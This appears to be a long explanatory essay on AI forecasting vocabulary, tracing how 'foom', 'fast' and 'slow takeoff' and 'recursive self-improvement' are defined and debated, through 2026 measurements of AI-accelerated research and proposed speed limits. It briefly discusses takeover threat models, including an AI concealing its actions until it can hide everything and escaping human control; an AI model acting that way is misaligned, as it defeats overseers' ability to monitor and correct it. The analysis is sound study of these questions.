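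The same users discussed whether the word was worth keeping. The user who started the thread said that "foom" meant acceleration through recursive self-improvement, whereas "hard takeoff" described only how great the acceleration was. Another user doubted that one word should cover both sudden jumps and self-improving AI. He estimated that 90 per cent of what he wanted to say would apply either to self-improving AI in general or to sudden jumps in general, including one caused by the discovery of a cache of ancient technology. He thought having to choose between the two might make him consider which he meant. The reply was that people discussed the combination often enough to need a short name for it.

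"Foom" had also become a verb. In *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, an AI that goes foom still improves itself quickly and recursively, until it can influence the world with unlimited strength. In *Why AI may not foom*, an AI can improve itself without fooming. The writer saw a decent chance that such an AI's intelligence would grow smoothly, at an exponential rate or slower. An AI equal to all the world's AI researchers combined would then progress at their rate and take decades to double its intelligence. At twenty years per doubling, it would be only eight times as intelligent after sixty years. The writer still worried that it might quickly monopolize many industries or hack into many computers, and then use the extra computing power to make itself superintelligent.

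In 2020, Barnett appeared to treat "foom" and "hard takeoff" as equivalent, although he still described a single AI that quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) equates the terms more loosely, in the phrase "fast takeoff (ie sudden FOOM)". It also links fast takeoff to surprise. Most people would still think that transformative AI was thirty years away, and researchers would need to have their alignment methods ready without trial and error. In 2008, Phil Goetz had wanted to keep surprise separate, and suggested that a very fast takeoff could follow years of warning.

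Some people still required more than a sudden gain before calling something foom. In another online exchange, about grokking, in which a neural network that has only memorized its training examples abruptly learns the rule behind them, one participant doubted that Yudkowsky would call it foom. The participant was probably right, since the network improves suddenly on a narrow task and gains no new ability to improve itself.

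### "Too late to save humanity"

In May 2023 the business news channel CNBC published a glossary of AI terms, which Newsio (2023) reposted. The glossary defines "fast takeoff or hard takeoff" without mentioning speed, as a phrase suggesting that if someone succeeds in building an AGI, "it will already be too late to save humanity". It defines "foom" as another way to say "hard takeoff".

CNBC's own example doesn't fit this definition. In it, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes that the takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors "could be slow or fast". Altman was talking about pace, and his sentence doesn't imply that humanity is lost once the first AGI exists. A takeoff that is fast in his sense could still turn out well.

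CNBC's definition probably began as the conclusion of an argument. If an AI can gain decisive power within days, and nobody has worked out how to align it, there may be no chance to correct the mistake once it exists. CNBC made that conclusion the meaning of "foom" and left out the reasoning. Under its definition, someone believes in foom if they expect many companies' AIs to push humans aside over fifty years and think nobody could stop this once AGI existed. Someone who expects a single AI to overtake the world in a week and treat everyone well does not. Under Yudkowsky's 2008 usage, only the second person would believe in foom.

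Some of the claims missing from the "foom" entry appear elsewhere in CNBC's glossary. It defines AGI as AI that can do most things as well as humans or better, "including improving itself", and the singularity as the moment when technological change becomes self-reinforcing.

A LessWrong user linked foom to disaster before journalists did, writing in the thread of about 2011 that if mainstream AI had produced a foom, "we wouldn't be here". The user's audience knew the argument and could supply the unstated assumption that the AI would be unfriendly, but most of CNBC's readers could not.

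CNET defined "foom" in almost the same words as CNBC, in a glossary that other sites copied. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT Glossary 41 AI Terms that Everyone Should Know* gives "foom" its own entry, lists "fast takeoff" and "hard takeoff" as alternative names, and has "might" where CNBC has "will". The entry in gsmarenas' *ChatGPT Glossary* is nearly identical. CNET most likely adapted CNBC's definition, or both took it from somewhere else. The glossaries therefore show that one definition reached a large audience, but they are poor evidence that several writers independently came to use the word this way.

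CNBC also reported that several blog posts and essays had described "foom" as an acronym for "Fast Onset of Overwhelming Mastery". This is almost certainly a later invention. Nic Smith told a newcomer in 2011 that the word was not an acronym, and AISafety.info suggests that it may imitate the sound of a substance instantly expanding to a huge volume. But the phrase is closer to the 2008 meaning than CNBC's own definition is, because it keeps the speed and decisive power, though it leaves out self-improvement and the single project.

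The word reached another general audience in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. Some memes about the affair imagined that OpenAI had reached AGI. The following week, the technology site BGR ran an explainer, *What Does AGI FOOM Mean*, whose full headline also asked whether readers should worry about ChatGPT "doing it". The headline applied the word to a product that millions of people were using, whereas Yudkowsky had been writing in 2008 about a machine that nobody knew how to build.

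The table compares some of these uses with the component claims of 2008.

| Use | Self-improvement | Speed | One project ahead | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's "FOOM", Overcoming Bias, 2008 | Yes, by people | Not required | No | Not mentioned |
| *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* | Yes | Quick | Not mentioned | Unlimited influence |
| *Why AI may not foom* | Yes | Faster than exponential, or in jumps | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
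| Hanson's reply, 2017 | Not required | Fast relative to the rest of the world | Yes | Beats the rest of the world |
| Barnett, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, 2020 | Proposed cause, perhaps not needed | Quick | Yes | Beyond the world's control |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2022 | Not mentioned | Fast and sudden | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| CNBC's glossary, in Newsio, 2023 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Too late to save humanity |

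### A label for pessimists?

There is much less evidence that "foom" has become a name for pessimists, as "doomer" has. The commenter who thought that people could build a superhuman Go program in a garage also wrote that "FOOM believers compulsively project trendlines", which labels a group and criticises how its members think. But an optimist could also believe in the trend in question, which was that each new AI takes less human labour to make.

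Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came closer in a tweet that CNBC used as its example for "foom". He told someone that they seemed to believe in "the ridiculous hard take-off 'foom' scenario" and that this made it sound as if they had "zero understanding of how everything works". He was rejecting the scenario and also judging a person by their apparent belief in it. Neither he nor the commenter wrote "foomer" or used "foom" for pessimism in general, and two remarks are too few to show how common such labels are.

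Pessimists may not have needed another word, because they already had "doom". Liron Shapira calls his interview show *Doom Debates*. When Steven Byrnes returned for the episode *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, Shapira recalled that they had agreed so much the first time that it was "not really a doom debate, it's just doom". The episode has a chapter on Byrnes's p(doom) and, more than an hour later, a separate one on "FOOM and Recursive Self-Improvement".

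### Byrnes's "Foom & Doom"

Byrnes had already separated the two subjects in 2025, in a pair of posts titled "Foom & Doom". The first is about how quickly AI might take off, and the second is about why it would be hard to align. He begins with the scenario people used to debate, in which a small team's AI quickly becomes superintelligent by improving itself. He doesn't endorse every detail of it, and he doesn't think a foom requires self-improvement.

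Byrnes expects rapid progress for a reason that resembles a claim Hanson rejected in 2017, that a team might pull far ahead by finding one last missing tool. He studies what he calls brain-like AGI, a possible future kind of AI that would learn somewhat as the human brain does. He thinks very little research may separate a version that hardly works from one that far surpasses people, so the team that gets it working could have a superintelligence soon afterwards. If he is right, the pace of progress in today's language models is weak evidence for or against the foom he expects, because it would come from a different kind of system.

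Byrnes thinks takeoff will be fast and alignment will be hard, but either could be true without the other. A team might build a superintelligence in a month and find that it does what they intended. Researchers might also have thirty years of gradual progress and still not know how to give an AI the goals they want. The two questions are still related, because a slow takeoff would give people more chances to test their methods on weaker systems and correct mistakes. Evidence for a slow takeoff would undermine Byrnes's first post and make the problem in his second less urgent, but it would not show that the problem was easy.

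## "Slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff"

A slow takeoff, as Paul Christiano defined it in 2018, could be over in less than ten years, though the phrase suggests that people would have decades to test alignment methods on weaker systems. Others had already defined the phrase by a different measure, so the same scenario can be slow by one definition and fast by the other.

### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's economy

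In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take. He measured from when a machine is roughly as intelligent as a human to when it is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. According to the research project AI Impacts, his fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom was interested in how much time people would have to react. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that he thought a slow takeoff would let governments respond and researchers test more powerful systems step by step.

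In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined slow and fast takeoff by the growth of the world economy. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output should likewise double in eight years before it doubles in two. A fast takeoff is one that doesn't follow this pattern.

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. If the two intervals could overlap, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because output that doubles in one year has usually at least doubled over any four years that include that year.

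Output that grows at a rate g doubles in T years when (1 + g)^T = 2, which gives g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore includes a four-year period when the world economy grows about six times as fast as it does today.

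### One future, two verdicts

Suppose that AI gradually becomes useful in more and more jobs, and that world output grows as follows.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 5% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 25% | 100% |

Output doubles over years five to eight, since 1.14 × 1.17 × 1.21 × 1.25 is about 2.02, and then doubles again in year nine alone. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff, and it also meets his parallel test of an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Suppose that no AI matches humans overall until the first day of year nine, when one laboratory's system does, and that three days later this system is far more intelligent than all of humanity. Bostrom would call this a fast takeoff. If the last step took eight months, he would call it moderate. Christiano would call it slow in either case, because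 output had already doubled over years five to eight. Even a foom in Yudkowsky's original sense would be part of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition if it happened in year nine.

Conversely, a takeoff can be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. Suppose governments ban all commercial use of a human-level AI, which then takes thirty years to become superintelligent in a laboratory while the economy grows at 3 per cent a year. When the governments lift the ban, output doubles within a year.

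*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a less contrived case. It splits the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part may grow steadily but start so small that it hardly affects total output until AI is about to transform the world. Economic growth would then change abruptly even though the technology developed slowly.

A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* tests this with numbers. It assumes that AI can replace human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from producing as much as humans to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of what it was when the doubling began. If human output grows at 3 per cent a year,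 total output multiplies by about 2.2 over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow.

The result depends on AI output tripling each year. If it grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as humans. Total output would have grown by only about 27 per cent in the four years before, so the takeoff would be fast, even though growth is smooth in both cases.

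### Why "slow" can mean "sooner"

Christiano wrote that slow takeoff "seems to mean that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". If superintelligence arrives in 2050 after a fast takeoff, the economy of 2049 may look much like today's. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems would already have doubled world output at least once by 2049. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with two curves, of which the "slow" one is higher at every point. The weaker systems could also help with AI research, which would make superintelligence arrive sooner.

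Yudkowsky objected to this phrasing when he and Christiano discussed the post online in September 2021, where the two were making different comparisons (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He called it "disingenuous" because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI to have a large impact later from now. Their estimates of when superintelligence will become possible depend on the same beliefs about AI that divide the two camps. For example, one person might expect superintelligence in 2032 with little warning, while another, who expects a slow takeoff, might expect rapid growth from 2042 and superintelligence in 2050.

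This part of the dispute was about wording. Christiano was comparing two paths to superintelligence at a given date, and Yudkowsky was comparing the forecasts that people actually hold. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a reader can't tell from the word "sooner" alone which one a writer is making.

Yudkowsky also said that Christiano had misdescribed the fast-takeoff view. Christiano had written that in a fast takeoff, growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent. Yudkowsky's main forecast was instead growth of about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

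### Where their forecasts differed

Most of the disagreement was about how AI would develop, not what the terms meant. Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's definition, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. He was confident that no four-year doubling would come before it. Christiano thought one probably would, although Astral Codex Ten reports that he put the probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

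Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one will have almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky largely accepted the first claim but disputed the second. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. He also said that no earlier cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas had carried a tenth of its transactions.

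He had more specific reasons to expect such thresholds with AI. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Regulation might also keep useful AI from affecting the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if approval still takes years, but an AI that has escaped human control does not have to wait for approval.

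Yudkowsky's old comparison between humans and other primates was harder for Christiano to answer. Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI companies try to make every system as useful as they can, so they should find the valuable changes early. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that a small change to a mind can give it many new abilities at once.

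The seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are a small part of the roughly 500 million since the Cambrian period. Astral Codex Ten calculates that the same share of AI's history since 1955 would be about a year, though it calls the comparison forced. Christiano's answer explains why apes might have changed abruptly, but companies can search only for improvements they know how to look for.

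Christiano also expected AI to take over AI research gradually. At some point it would double the field's speed, then perhaps double it again six months later and again three months after that. He argued that if one system could "go foom in a day", another system years earlier could have done it in a month and would have foomed first. Yudkowsky answered that weaker systems need not be capable of a slower version of the same process. As in his nuclear comparison, a tiny difference can separate a process that dies out from one that runs away, so a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by only a month.

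Some of the exchange was about what Christiano's terms meant. Yudkowsky asked whether an old-fashioned program that helped lay out a chip would count as doubling the speed of AI research. Christiano said the output of the entire field had to double, with all the usual bottlenecks included. Yudkowsky still doubted that anyone could measure progress in AI well enough to say when it had doubled.

Christiano had also assumed that someone who expected AI to end the world suddenly would expect it to make fortunes suddenly too. By the end of their discussion, he understood that Yudkowsky did not expect this, largely because of regulation, which left them with fewer predictions to bet on. Christiano expected the income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated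 for five years or leapt ahead in two.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to betting on whether world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, and said that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only when the world ended, and they stopped for the night without settling terms. Christiano reasonably complained that Yudkowsky shouldn't claim credit for past surprises without saying in advance what he expected.

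### What people meant when Barnett asked

Matthew Barnett had noticed the confusion by February 2020. When he asked people who argued for a slow or fast takeoff to define the term precisely, they often gave a meaning quite different from the one he had assumed. He gave no figures for how common this was, but he catalogued about a dozen definitions.

Several definitions of takeoff speed measure different things. Tobias Baumann proposed tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity grows. He allowed for measuring time by economic growth or social change as well as by the calendar. Barnett added "no takeoff" for the view that AI will never push economic growth to very high levels. He also listed a "Hansonian 'slow' takeoff", but warned that Hanson didn't expect slow growth.

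A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* made the kind of mistake that Barnett described, taking "takeoff" to mean the growth of AI's capabilities around human level. The commenter realized this after seeing Christiano's definition and asked whether that growth had a name. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* call its speed "capabilities takeoff speed" and distinguish it from "impact takeoff speed".

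The same person's forecast can sound faster or slower depending on the starting point. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* assumes that AGI arrives by 2100 and estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. It gives a 50 per cent chance that this takes less than three years. The chance falls to about 30 per cent when only tasks in AI research and development are counted. The author expects AI to automate its own field first, so AI research would already be moving faster by the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work.

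### From "continuous" to "slow"

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff is mostly that progress will be continuous, with each AI only somewhat better than the last. Of the words "continuous", "gradual" and "slow", only "continuous" describes the absence of a jump, but readers can easily move from one to the next and conclude that there will be plenty of time.

Continuous growth can still be very fast, as in an economy whose doubling time keeps halving. A takeoff can also be discontinuous but slow by Bostrom's time-based definition. For example, an AI might gain fifty years' worth of progress in a day and then take a century to become superintelligent.

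Progress can also be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. An Astral Codex Ten post gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate of improvement, transforms society. Yudkowsky similarly argues that progress on earlier inventions can look gradual in hindsight to someone who picks the right graph.

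### Raemon's complaint

In late September 2024, the LessWrong user Raemon criticized the term "slow takeoff" in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Raemon had long assumed that it meant a takeoff that would take longer to arrive. Christiano expected takeoff to be both smoother and later, which made the two ideas easier to confuse. But Raemon thought a smooth takeoff would, on average, come sooner, because people would use AI for AI research earlier. Raemon also expected policymakers who heard "slow" to think they had more time.

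Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", but would also have accepted "soft" and "hard". Raemon thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" were accurate but too long for people to use consistently. A poll under Raemon's post included other pairs, such as "gradual" and "abrupt", "long" and "short", and "predictable" and "unpredictable".

One commenter objected that "smooth" missed what mattered most, the time between the first AI able to transform the world and one that is far superhuman. If the first takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train and the second takes 10³⁴, progress could be entirely smooth and the gap only a year. The commenter was tempted by "long duration" and "short duration". Raemon thought these had too many syllables, and another reader found "long takeoff" too close to "long timelines", which refers to how far away advanced AI is.

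Another commenter thought that "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" still implied that ordinary people could keep up. They suggested "external" for a takeoff that runs through the wider economy and "internal" for one inside an AI system. Raemon thought these terms tied takeoff too closely to a particular mechanism. Someone else doubted that any pair of words would be enough, since one person used "slow" to mean more than ten years and another used it to mean more than six months. They preferred to name a starting point and an end point and estimate the time between them.

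At least one reader thought the original words were fine. This reader took "fast" to describe the slope of the curve, so a takeoff that starts later but rises more steeply is faster, even if it finishes last. This usage is natural and fits Christiano's definition better than Raemon's first reading did. The reader still agreed that the terms caused confusion, and suggested calling a takeoff "rapid" or "gradual" and its onset "soon" or "late".

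## "Recursive self-improvement" in 2026

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for foom relied on recursive self-improvement, by which he meant an AI rewriting its own code. By 2026 people also used the phrase for an AI that builds its successor, for AI tools that make human researchers faster, and for progress that keeps accelerating without extra people or computers. People using different definitions can therefore give different but correct answers about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

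According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "erupted on social media" after the AI company Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, up from below 5 per cent before Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool. That increase doesn't show that Claude redesigned itself, or how much faster Anthropic's research went. Other writers also used the phrase loosely. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* has the subtitle "Thoughts on the automation of AI research", as if the two were the same. Willison (2026) tagged a chart of OpenAI researchers' daily spending on coding agents "recursive-self-improvement", though a blog tag is probably not a considered definition.

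### What each meaning would require

Tom Cunningham is an economist at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In June, his *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) set out passages from twenty-eight works, starting with I. J. Good's from 1965. He found that nobody had reused most of the terms after they were coined. "Recursive self-improvement" was one of the few that many writers used, but they defined it differently.

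The oldest meaning in the collection is an AI that alters its own design. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 of a "seed AI" built for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro similarly described a system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself. We would observe this if an AI changed its own code or trained network and then made its next improvement better than the old version could have. A model that helps train a different model doesn't meet this test, because it remains unchanged.

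In Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark used the phrase for an AI that designs and develops its own successor "fully autonomously", and added that "we are not there yet". The evidence for this would be a better model that no human had worked on, from the first plan to the end of training. Ajeya Cotra's milestones for automation, which Cunningham also quotes, suggest intermediate tests. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can just barely keep producing results without people, and "parity" when removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would make the field more productive. A laboratory could pass all three and still employ researchers, for example because a regulator required it, so counting the staff would not show which milestones it had reached.

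In another piece from June, Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. Measuring that speed-up would require comparing a company's progress with what the same people and computers would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe directly. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) listed Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use an even broader definition, counting any feedback from AI to the improvement of AI as recursive self-improvement. That definition has little to do with AI in particular, since people have long used tools to make better tools.

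The most demanding use of the phrase concerns growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) stopped using it as a technical term because of the confusion around it. They ask instead whether AI progress shows "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI is enough to speed up further progress even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In practice these inputs are growing quickly. The paper cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025 and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI progress could therefore be accelerating because companies are hiring more people and buying more chips.

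| What the phrase refers to | What one would need to observe | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| An AI alters its own design | The altered AI makes better improvements than the old version could | The AI writes code for a different model |
| An AI builds its successor | A better model with no human work in it | AI writes most of the code while people direct the research |
| AI speeds up human researchers | More progress than the same staff and computers would make without AI | Researchers use AI a great deal |
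| Acceleration sustains itself | Growth speeds up while staff and computing power stay fixed | Growth speeds up during a year of hiring and buying chips |

None of these guarantees the others. An AI might build its successor without human help but take longer over each new model, because the easy improvements had already been made. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree with him about what would actually happen. In their models, full automation is not sufficient for a self-sustaining acceleration if the difficulty of finding good ideas rises fast enough, or if research has to wait for something that AI can't supply. Nor is it necessary, since a fixed team of people could still be doing part of the work during the acceleration.

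### How strong the feedback must be

In the paper's simplest model that includes AI, progress comes from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles each time the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level halves. Greater efficiency affects later research because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and because more efficient training produces more capable AI, which then helps with the research.

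Economists measure such effects with elasticities, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Let a be the direct effect of efficiency on the amount of new improvement per year, b the effect of AI capability on that amount, and c the effect of efficiency on capability. Acceleration sustains itself if

a + b × c > 1.

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, which gives a total of 0.8. When efficiency doubles, yearly improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Efficiency is still growing, but its percentage growth rate has fallen by 13 per cent because yearly improvement has less than doubled. If AI becomes twice as useful in research and b rises to 1.6, the total is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies yearly improvement by 2.3, and the growth rate rises by 15 per cent. The threshold here, a total of 1, is stricter than k = 1 in Yudkowsky's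 chain reaction. A constant k above 1 produces steady exponential growth, which is only the borderline case here.

To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They estimated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain since coding agents appeared at 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, while a 15 per cent gain would make it about four times as productive. AI could therefore be more than doubling research productivity without the acceleration sustaining itself.

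These numbers are quite uncertain. The 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and METR's note on the paper calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The paper also reports ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so it doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even if AI passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose training has two stages that use equal computing power, and AI learns to improve only one. Even if that stage came to need almost no computing power, the other would need as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They also think AI might accelerate mainly on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while improving much less at other work the economy needs.

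### Which disagreements disappear

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and wrote that it "is starting to happen" across the industry. In their paper, whose surviving September text is dated three days later, the economists concluded that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

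These two statements are compatible. Amodei described AI that speeds up the work of building AI, and the economists accept that this feedback exists. They asked whether it could keep accelerating progress without more staff or chips, which Amodei's sentence doesn't address.

Amodei also used "recursive self-improvement" in a different sense from his own company's June report. In September, he claimed that it was starting at Anthropic and linked to the report, in which Favaro and Clark had written that it had not arrived. He meant the process itself, while they meant the end of the process, when AI needs no human help, so the two statements don't conflict.

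People still disagree, or are at least uncertain, about how much faster AI could make research. "Drastically faster" could mean many things, and an AI that makes research 20 per cent faster presents a much smaller problem than one that makes it five times as fast. We can't find out which is closer to the truth by settling on a definition.

### A quarter of the work

In a September post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, though the 26 per cent figure might lead a reader to expect a much larger speed-up.

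Arithmetic shows why it need not be. If the work Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the time and now took none, while everything else went at the old pace, the whole would take 74 per cent as long as before and so be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the overall speed, people would also have to do the remaining work almost one and a half times as fast. In practice, the work Claude leads still takes time because people supervise it.

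The tasks may also differ in how much they contribute. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot takes the low-hanging fruit. If it picks a quarter of the apples, but a person could have picked those in a few minutes, it saves much less than a quarter of the day.

Both figures come from Anthropic, which chose what to count and used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. They are better evidence of a rapid change between February and August than of the exact size of Claude's share.

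An outside assessment by METR followed in November, based on eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main conclusion, that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up was 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI.

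This may not reverse Anthropic's finding, although it appears to. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. That is less than a twofold acceleration, although the upper part of METR's range would exceed twofold. Staff also told METR that research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR's findings therefore support Clark's "prosaic" version much better than his "maximalist" one.

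The estimate depends heavily on method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

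Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### Acceleration without a vertical asymptote

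Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. Forethought's August 2026 paper uses the term more loosely and shows that growth can keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity in a finite time.

One of its examples is an AI whose ability rises by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, ability would be about 310 times its starting level. The growth rate would rise every month, reaching 120 per cent in the twelfth month and 240 per cent in the twenty-fourth, but it would never become infinite.

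The paper emphasizes the "generation time", which is how long one turn of the feedback loop takes. Suppose an AI has an ability of 1 and each turn adds the square of its current ability. Its ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each turn takes six months, it reaches the last figure after two and a half years. This is very fast, but ability remains finite at any given date because only a finite number of turns fit before then and each adds a finite amount. The usual equation for such growth (dA/dt = A², with t in units of six months) assumes that the AI improves continuously, and it gives infinite ability after only six months.

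A vertical asymptote requires the turns to shorten quickly enough. If they take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time still grows without limit. If each takes half as long as the one before, like the doublings in hyperbolic growth, infinitely many turns fit into a finite time, and the AI's ability becomes infinite even if it gains only one point per turn. The author doubts that anyone could shorten the whole loop like this, since better methods for the main stage of training take months and new chip-making machines could take decades.

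The paper therefore describes a more likely path in several phases. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Automation then shortens each improvement cycle, and growth accelerates. Once the cycles can't get much shorter, AI may settle into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off as it approaches some limit. Measurements from the accelerating phase alone could not show whether the curve was heading for an asymptote. For the same reason, the economists' test can show whether acceleration is currently self-sustaining but not how it will end.

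The lack of an asymptote is not very reassuring on its own. If automation made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would have to deal with a decade of change every year.

### "Full" recursive self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". The word "full" matters because he had written in September that recursive self-improvement was already starting. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that he distinguishes using AI to help with development from the full version, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. This restores the distinction Clark drew in June.

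News reports did not always specify that recursive self-improvement happens without human help. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, defines it as AI systems using their own improvements to build more capable versions, which doesn't exclude human help. The story also reports Amodei's view that AI can't yet build its successors without people. A reader who relied on the definition alone would think he wanted to prevent something Anthropic was already doing.

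Amodei proposed that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. In the Forethought paper's terms, this sets a minimum generation time. With a 60-day wait, at most six new models a year could each help build the next, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. That would rule out a vertical asymptote by this route, though each model could still be a much larger advance than the last. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would allow up to 26 models a year.

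Two days later Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, attacked the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. He wrote of what would follow "once RSI takes off", so he saw it as still to come. For the sake of argument, he assumed six more generations of Claude, for which the 14-day waits would total twelve weeks. Besides using the phrase differently, he and Amodei disagree about what to do. Häggström thinks that the companies have to stop, while Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable.

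## The sharp left turn as Soares argued it in 2022

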